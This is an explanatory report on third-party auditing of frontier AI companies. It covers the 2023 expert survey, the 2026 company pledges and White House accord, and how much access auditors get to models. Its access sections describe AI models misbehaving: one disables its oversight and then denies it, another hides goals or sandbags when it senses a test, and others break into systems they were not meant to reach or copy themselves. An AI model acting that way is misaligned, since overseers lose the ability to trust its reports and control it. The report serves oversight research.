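# Third-party auditing of frontier AI: broad support and disagreement about what it means

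## What a third-party audit of an AI company consists of

A third-party audit of an AI company is an examination of the company's AI systems or practices by an outside body that reports its conclusion to others. The debate about such audits mostly concerns frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For years outsiders tested these models mainly through the interfaces customers use. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. In September, Krywko (2026) noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous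 AI audit entails.

### The financial audit as a model

Most people know the word "audit" from company accounts. A company's managers draw up financial statements. An outside accounting firm examines ledgers, contracts and bank records, and checks the statements against accounting rules that the company did not write. The firm signs an opinion, which investors rely on because they will never see the ledgers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firm. Congress created the board in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron. It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct.

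*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to AI. It treats the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its risks, as the counterpart of the financial statement, and a company's safety and security measures as the counterpart of the internal controls that an accountant would test. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so the proposal is partly an argument for their own profession. The comparison is still useful because it shows which parts of financial auditing are missing in AI.

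AI companies publish claims that an auditor can check. Besides system cards, many publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies with one by May 2025. The claims vary in quality. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before releasing a system, an auditor can confirm the claim and learn almost nothing.

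Evidence is harder to obtain. At the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, but a few had more. When the nonprofit METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on this nonpublic evidence. For a later review, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This work resembles a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues count the sabotage review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can support.

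The criteria are the weakest part of an AI audit. AI has no body of rules with the standing of accounting standards. Under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, companies are due to have their auditors by a December deadline, but Stan gives January dates for the companies' control standards. AI also has no standard form of audit opinion and no supervisor of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create such a supervisor, and concluded in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. The arrangements made that autumn changed what some auditors can see, but did much less to change the criteria they judge against.

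Financial auditing also has failures to learn from. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, which left the firm checking work it had helped design. Even without such conflicts, auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They offer "reasonable assurance", a high but limited degree of confidence, while much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. AI audits can also go out of date in a way that audits of annual accounts largely don't, because the accounts cover a year that is over. AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

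### Who does the checking

In a first-party check, the company examines itself. The most formal version is internal audit, which dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might set one up. Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, and reporting directly to the board gives them some distance from the managers they examine, but they are still part of the company.

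A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in the company, typically a customer inspecting a supplier, while a third-party check comes from a body with no such stake. Some researchers of algorithmic auditing instead reserve "third-party" for people who have no contract with the company and class a hired auditor as second-party, which would make nearly every arrangement now under discussion second-party. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have run on each other's models are also hard to classify, because Brundage and colleagues list them as third-party work even though a competitor has an interest in the result.

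Six outside bodies come up most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what models can do autonomously and reviews companies' own risk assessments; in August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months.
- Apollo Research began in 2023 as what Apollo Research (2024) called an evaluation organisation for "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' aims.
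- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that investigates model behaviour and builds open tools for doing so.
- Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names it as an assessor alongside the three organisations above.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before their release.
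- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work for the American government.

Brundage and colleagues say that pre-release tests by the two government bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Neither body certifies a company as safe. Firms from other trades may join the six. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators, and Homewood and colleagues also consider accounting firms, law firms and security auditors. Their most modest option is a review by a Big Four accounting firm alone, while more ambitious versions add an evaluation firm or other subject experts.

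### What gets checked

An outsider can test a model, examine the systems around it, or review how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues describe the trade-offs between these approaches. Testing gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, for instance whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon and whether its refusals hold up when a user tries to get around them. The results soon go out of date because new models and new ways of defeating safeguards keep appearing; the paper cites a figure of one major release roughly every 110 days. Good results also don't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Assessing that risk requires examining access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance review examines who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Its findings last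 longest and cost least to obtain, but they are the least direct evidence of how the model behaves.

For a long time, outside evaluators focused on the model, often testing the finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a company may use a model internally long before customers get it, and the risk depends partly on whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo sells this kind of work and so benefits from the argument, but a test of the finished model can't show how well a company monitors internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls during training, evaluation and internal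 use.

Homewood and colleagues define a compliance review as an outside assessment of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They separate it from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. If a framework requires a certain test before each release, the compliance reviewer checks whether the company ran the test, while the adequacy reviewer checks whether the test would have detected the danger. A company with an undemanding framework could do well in the compliance review and badly in the adequacy review, and someone who read that it had "passed an outside audit" would not know which one it had passed.

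### Audit, evaluation, assurance and certification

Specialists use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" in overlapping ways. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model, system or organisation, and verification as confirming that a particular claim is true. In their definition, an audit may draw on both, but it must be systematic and aim to assure others that information is accurate or that a company meets the relevant standards. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, also requires deep access to non-public information. By this definition, a laboratory that runs a thousand prompts through a public chatbot has evaluated the chatbot but has not audited the company.

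Other authors use the terms differently. Homewood and colleagues call a check against a company's own framework a "review" rather than an "audit", on the grounds that audits usually involve legal obligations, more formal procedures and a higher level of confidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those examinations together with a check of the process behind them. The paper's choice is partly about tone, since it associates "audit" with something retrospective and punitive. Internal auditors, whose vocabulary Gomez and colleagues follow, use "assurance" to mean evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

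Certification is narrower than auditing, since a certifier only confirms that a company or product meets a written standard. The company can then display the certificate. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. No comparable certificate yet covers whether a frontier model is safe to release, and auditing might also be the wrong model for that question, according to an early paper by Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023). *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* preferred the umbrella term "external scrutiny" and suggested that outside examiners might be better understood as scientists, who look for dangers not yet written into a standard, than as auditors, who compare a system with best practice. The disagreement has practical consequences because the White House accord, as Anthropic describes it, commits companies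 to work with external "auditors or evaluators", and an evaluator may deliver test results without reaching a verdict on the company.

### Why published information is not enough

The case for auditors is stronger because AI companies withhold a good deal of information. If they published everything, anyone with the expertise could check them. Some of their reasons for withholding information are hard to dispute. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could help someone build one, and a full description of a safeguard shows attackers where it might be weak. Anthropic also cites commercial sensitivity, giving information about computing power and training as examples.

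What companies publish often omits details that outsiders need to reach a judgement. Brundage and colleagues give as examples the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Tests of public products cannot fill this gap, because a developer may keep its riskiest models for internal use. Incentives are another reason for outside audits. Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years while making fraudulent claims about safety. Outsiders may want a second opinion even on a more honest AI developer, because a company that would rather not find a problem may not look very hard for it.

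An auditor can get around this by reading the confidential material and publishing a conclusion about it. Readers of METR's review cannot see the five passages that Anthropic removed from its public report, but they know that someone outside the company has. They can then rely less on Anthropic and more on METR, which helps only if METR is competent, free to disagree and able to keep secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, the theft of an access key for public models and systematic probing of its public-facing systems, but it believes that no sensitive information leaked.

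### Five questions to ask of any audit

Anderljung and colleagues listed the decisions that a developer must give up some control over for outside scrutiny to be independent: who the examiners are and how they are paid, what they study and how, what access they get, and what happens to their results. Subject, methods and access belong together because they all limit what an examiner can find out. Treating the publication of results and their consequences as separate questions, and adding the standard the examiners judge by, gives five questions.

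1. What does the auditor see? The answer depends on which subjects and methods the agreement allows, and on access, which can stop at a model's outputs, extend to its weights and internal computations (white-box access), or approach what the company's own risk researchers have (employee-like access).
2. Who does the auditor depend on? Whoever selects, pays or can dismiss an auditor has some hold over it.
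3. What does the auditor judge against? The yardstick may be the company's own policy, a law, an industry standard or the auditor's own judgement.
4. What may the auditor publish? Many agreements give the company a redaction right, the right to have certain information removed from a report before it appears.
5. What follows from a bad finding? A company might have to delay a release, or it might have to do nothing.

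Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a current agreement with mixed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will assess the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests. They will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning text and some of OpenAI's unpublished tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff members and decides on any request to see more. The announcement does not mention a standard that OpenAI's tests must meet. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's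 board, but the announced terms do not commit OpenAI to any particular action in response.

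## Who supports outside audits, and what they were asked to support

Experts on AI safety endorsed outside audits in a 2023 survey. Company heads have since made several pledges of their own, and in September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that includes an outside check. The wording differs each time, so supporters would have to accept different things.

### The 2023 survey

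In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Each respondent rated 30 statements, and could rate another 20, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or could answer "I don't know".

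The statement on audits read, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Of the 51 respondents, 43 strongly agreed, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. The 98% in the paper's abstract combines those who strongly agreed and those who somewhat agreed.

The sentence specifies that the company arranges the audit and that it happens before deployment. It doesn't specify what the auditor may see, what standard applies, whether anyone outside the company reads the result, or what the company must do if the result is bad. The survey opened with definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices", but didn't define "audit". Respondents could strongly agree whether they pictured two weeks of prompts through a customer interface or inspectors reading internal documents. A recent example was fairly narrow. Before releasing GPT-4,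 OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test the model for risky behaviour such as long-horizon planning.

The 98% should also be compared with support for the other statements, because respondents agreed with almost all of them. A majority supported 49 of the 50 statements. Average support was 85.2%, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Six other statements reached 98%, including one that labs should closely monitor how people use their systems. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, which leaves about 22 seconds for each compulsory statement and less for anyone who answered the optional ones.

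Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had been less abstract and had specified how to carry out each practice. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", since standard-setters can take a practice with broad support and work out the details. This is a reasonable use of the survey, but a more modest one than their publicity might suggest. *New Survey*, a blog post about the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, refers to "overwhelming expert support" for audits.

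### Support for more specific proposals

Several other statements in the survey concerned outside scrutiny, and some were more detailed. The table gives the share of people who took a position on each one. The rest were neutral or didn't know.

| What AGI labs should do | People answering | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | 51 | 84.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
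| Commission external red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave) before deployment | 51 | 82.4% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Increase outside scrutiny in proportion to a model's capabilities | 51 | 62.7% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| Publish results or summaries of outside scrutiny, with exceptions | 38 | 50.0% | 39.5% | 2.6% |
| Commission third-party audits of their governance structures | 37 | 45.9% | 40.5% | 2.7% |
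| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 51 | 41.2% | 43.1% | 5.9% |
| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before deployment | 39 | 17.9% | 41.0% | 15.4% |

Total agreement stays high for most of these, at 89.5% for publishing results and 86.5% for audits of how a company governs itself (governance audits). But the share who strongly agree falls from 84% for model audits to 46% for governance audits. Schuett and colleagues think governance audits may have scored lower because fewer people had heard of them. The statement on governance audits was also optional, and 14 of the 51 respondents skipped it. Its 32 supporters are 86.5% of those who answered but only 63% of those who took the survey. Skipping a question near the end of a survey is weak evidence of doubt, but those 14 people can't be counted as supporters.

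The statement on publication contains a large exception. Labs should publish the results or summaries of outside scrutiny "unless this would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself produce significant risk". A company could claim to have complied whether it removed one paragraph about a biological hazard or half of an auditor's report on commercial grounds. The statement doesn't specify who decides what counts as "unduly".

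The phrase "before deploying" also doesn't necessarily cover a company's internal use of a model. The survey had a separate statement that labs should treat internal deployment much like external deployment, including by assessing risks beforehand. Of the 36 people who rated it, 77.8% agreed, but only 27.8% agreed strongly. Some of the 98% may have been thinking only of products about to reach customers.

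### Who the experts were

Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, with some people counted in more than one group. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Of these, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The named respondents also include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, but nobody from an accounting or auditing firm.

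The survey invited people based on their knowledge and experience of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledges that this probably favoured people its authors already knew of. It suggests that later surveys should include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their views on audits would have been especially useful, since they have worked under outside inspection and know the burden it imposes.

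Two later reviewers of the paper were generally positive but had doubts about the sample and the questions. One concern was that the survey over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms. Another was that a large share of respondents were lab staff and some statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab employees were partly rating their own employers' policies. The audit statement is one such statement, since the paper gives third-party model audits as its example of a planned practice, citing an announcement by OpenAI.

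However, the breakdown by sector suggests that lab staff did not inflate the result for audits. On a scale from -2 to 2, they rated third-party model audits 1.80 on average, while academics and civil society both averaged 1.82. Lab staff did give higher ratings overall across the 50 statements, but they gave lower ratings than the other groups to some practices that would constrain their employers more directly. For pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, they averaged 1.36, and the other two groups both averaged 1.91. These numbers are only suggestive, because the groups are small and none of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. The reviewers' worry about safety-minded respondents is harder to dismiss, because it also applies to the academics and civil society groups.

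The most serious criticism is that the statements measured only agreement in principle. One reviewer asked whether respondents would still support third-party audits that significantly delayed product releases. Nobody can tell from the data, because the survey presented no trade-offs for any practice and did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Twenty-one of the invited experts discussed the difficulties at an online workshop the authors held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. Asked what stood in the way of good practice, participants mentioned the lack of criteria for model audits. They also mentioned liability, since a company that discloses a risk it has identified may be creating evidence for a lawsuit, and competition, since a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same. They wanted researchers to work out, among other things, how outsiders could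 examine models without exposing sensitive information and what a robust auditing system would consist of.

### What the company heads promised

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues found a public plan for third-party model audits at OpenAI but none at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. That July, seven companies, including these three as well as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would conduct internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. The promise covered testing of systems, so a company could keep it by hiring specialists to attack a model for a few weeks without letting them examine how the company makes release decisions.

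The pledges of September 2026 went further. They followed a summer in which several companies reported that their models had broken into or reached systems they were not supposed to access. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful AI and promised outside evaluators a lasting place at the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge as permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. The headline's "access to the company" is broader than "access to its safety practices", and "permanent" describes how long the access lasts but not how deep it goes. Anthropic supplied more of the terms in October.

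Amodei's reason for the pledge was that Anthropic controls what it discloses. The company already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Ball, who grades AI companies on their documentation, took this as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete. If the problem is that the company selects the evidence, evaluators would need to see more than what it selects for them. The external testing promised in 2023 would have left that selection largely with the companies.

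Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge on the same day. Other company leaders also responded to Amodei, but they may not have endorsed outside evaluation. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the heads of some of the largest AI companies as joining the call for a slowdown. Amodei's essay combined that call with the promise about evaluators, and a rival could support the first without offering the second. A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too, but it bears the burden of letting outsiders in by itself, whatever its rivals do.

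By November, Amodei was no longer relying on pledges alone and had set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay separately lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards those principles. It argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

### The White House accord

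President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Later White House statements name Musk's company as SpaceX. No executive from Microsoft or Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments, is among the six.

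The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning roughly whether it pursues the aims its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
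2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

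Under the accord, outsiders examine a company's controls, while the statement in the 2023 survey had them examine the model. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who never runs a dangerous-capability test, as long as that auditor examines whether the company's own testing and monitoring work. It could satisfy the survey's statement with a thorough test of a model and no examination of the company's controls. The accord's version has the advantage of covering training and internal use, but it makes the audit depend on the controls that the company has chosen to adopt.

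In the third layer, an "auditor or evaluator" gives a committee of the board a conclusion about controls. That sounds more like an auditor's job than an evaluator's, but the wording lets a company hire either. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers provides for publication or for a report to the government.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump did not seem to expect much from outside inspection. He told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to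 come out and get into these models," and instead named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses.

The signatories presented the document as provisional. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Critics wanted legislation first, and Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

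### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the main terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord, a weaker commitment than the one to hire an auditor.

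The auditor's job looks slightly different in the two documents. In September, an independent auditor or evaluator was to assess whether controls work. In December, an external auditor is to monitor model safety, which could mean continuing work on the models themselves. The difference may be accidental, since the December text is a short public statement and probably wasn't drafted as a contract. Still, a company choosing an outside firm in late December could follow the September wording and commission a single review of procedures, or follow the December wording and commission months of monitoring.

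The order of the deadlines matters more. A company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess, so the two sides may agree on the scope and fee without knowing how demanding the standards will be. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore meet on 31 January, the day the standards are due, and review the company's compliance without an audit report. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract, setting standards and scheduling the committee meeting, before any outsider had reached a conclusion about its controls.

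### Who may do the work

The accord also leaves open who is qualified to assess the controls, which is the main criticism in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), published in *Fortune*. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord as progress for an industry that has mostly checked itself. But she objects that it calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

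Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to run tests within a narrow scope, and the firm writes a favourable report. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the major risks lay outside that scope. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it has reviewed its own work, and apart from the word "independent", nothing in the accord's description of the third layer clearly rules that out. A harder case is when the assessor finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or presses for a narrower scope. The board committee can act on the problem only if it receives the original finding unaltered.

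She proposes remedies from established assurance work. Assessors would disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms an assessor's competence and impartiality, would be a further check where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so such rules would bring it business. The definitions are still missing, however, and the companies have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December without them.

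The commercial interest matters more for the remedy. An accreditation scheme borrowed from cybersecurity would probably suit firms like Schellman better than nonprofits like METR, which specialise in testing what models can do. Desai partly concedes this, saying that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She cites a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For now a signatory can hire either kind of specialist, or both, and the accord gives it no reason to prefer the one more likely to find a problem.

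## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Access ranges from typing questions into a finished model to reading employees' messages, and each increase lets an auditor answer questions they otherwise couldn't. But the levels don't strictly build on each other, since an auditor could read every internal report at a company and still be unable to query its models.

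### Querying the model

With black-box access, an auditor can test whether a model will do something dangerous when someone tries to make it. The auditor might run a fixed set of test questions, or spend days looking for a way around the model's refusals. If the model gives working instructions for a weapon, the auditor can report the problem without knowing how the model works internally. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works the same way for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open the question of when an auditor needs deeper access.

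*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit usually requires more than querying the model. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, whose business is testing models. Their main point is that queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that there are none. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so auditors try the ones that seem relevant and may miss unusual ones. They also can't tell which part of a product produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question, and a thief who copied the model wouldn't have the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

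When Casper and colleagues published their paper, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, used only black-box access and some limited documentation. The paper concluded that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. Disclosure would burden a company very little, and without it a reader can't tell whether an auditor found nothing after a thorough search or because it lacked the access to search properly.

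### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. An auditor who can read the raw text can investigate why a model did something, and in particular whether signs of a test led it to behave well.

When Apollo Research tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, it could not read the model's reasoning. In one test, o1 disabled its own oversight mechanism and then denied having done so. Apollo had to rely on the same model to summarise its reasoning, and according to OpenAI's system card for o1, nobody knows whether the summaries were faithful.

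Newer models' reasoning often includes speculation that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of this evaluation awareness on o3, a later OpenAI model. When researchers deleted such speculation from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who saw only o3's answers could therefore have underestimated how often it would misbehave outside a test. The experiment required permission to edit o3's reasoning as well as read it.

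Companies could also make access to chains of thought less useful by building models that don't reason in readable text. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that competition may push developers towards such models. It notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, comes from reading chains of thought.

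### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. It lets an auditor test whether the model still has a dangerous ability that its safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. An auditor who can do the same learns what someone who stole the model could make it do. Companies can partly meet this need by giving auditors access to a version with reduced safety training, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have both that version and the ability to fine-tune.

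White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. With these, an auditor can check for information that the model is processing but doesn't write down. In Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations suggested such suspicion in 6.5%. A newer Anthropic method found signs of it 16% of the time when the output had never mentioned it. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they are Anthropic's own measurements and methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect. An outsider would need access to the activations to check them.

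Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in two models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo argues that if a company uses a technique like this in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent, unless the company can show they don't need it.

White-box access can also give an auditor better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Using queries alone, the auditor could only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander. If the auditor could also see the activations, they could test whether the model's internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If it doesn't, the model has little basis for this kind of pandering.

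Searching for failures also becomes more efficient. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, and follow those calculations instead of guessing. Some of the prompts found this way look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. But the advantage over black-box testing is not always large. The paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from prompts researchers had developed on an openly available model and then reused.

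A more practical reason for wanting the weights is that another team may need them to reproduce a test, said Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But even full access to a model doesn't include the harness, the software that turns the model into an agent. A weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who examines only the weights may misjudge what the agent can do.

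### Following the training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various points during training. An auditor with access to them can investigate how the model came to behave as it does, and whether a problem appeared during training but was no longer visible later. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for this kind of audit. It focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

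Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions. It might, for example, openly state an aim that the finished model conceals. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice, so for now the argument rests on plausibility. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it wants to sell the assessments it recommends.

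Tests on checkpoints can reveal that a tendency arose, but an auditor needs the training data to determine whether training encouraged it. Much of the later training of frontier models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives higher or lower scores for its attempts. A checkpoint might pretend to share its developers' aims during an artificial test. This would be far more worrying if the model had done the same in real training and received high scores for it, which an auditor can learn only from the records of those attempts.

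A third kind of evidence is the developer's own log of what it noticed during training and how it responded. If a developer sees alarming reasoning in a chain of thought, it can look for the cause or train the model on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. Each such repair may be sensible by itself, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. An auditor could not tell that this had happened from reading the finished model's chain of thought.

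In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published that September, Apollo Research argued that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The essay also describes what a misaligned model might do inside a company long before release, such as setting up unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with its successor's training. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators with the same level of access as employees.

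An auditor who arrives at the end of development can't prevent an incident that happens earlier, but an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI's own staff had employee access and did not prevent it. An outsider might have looked harder or in different places, but we can't tell that from the incident.

### Documents, staff and internal messages

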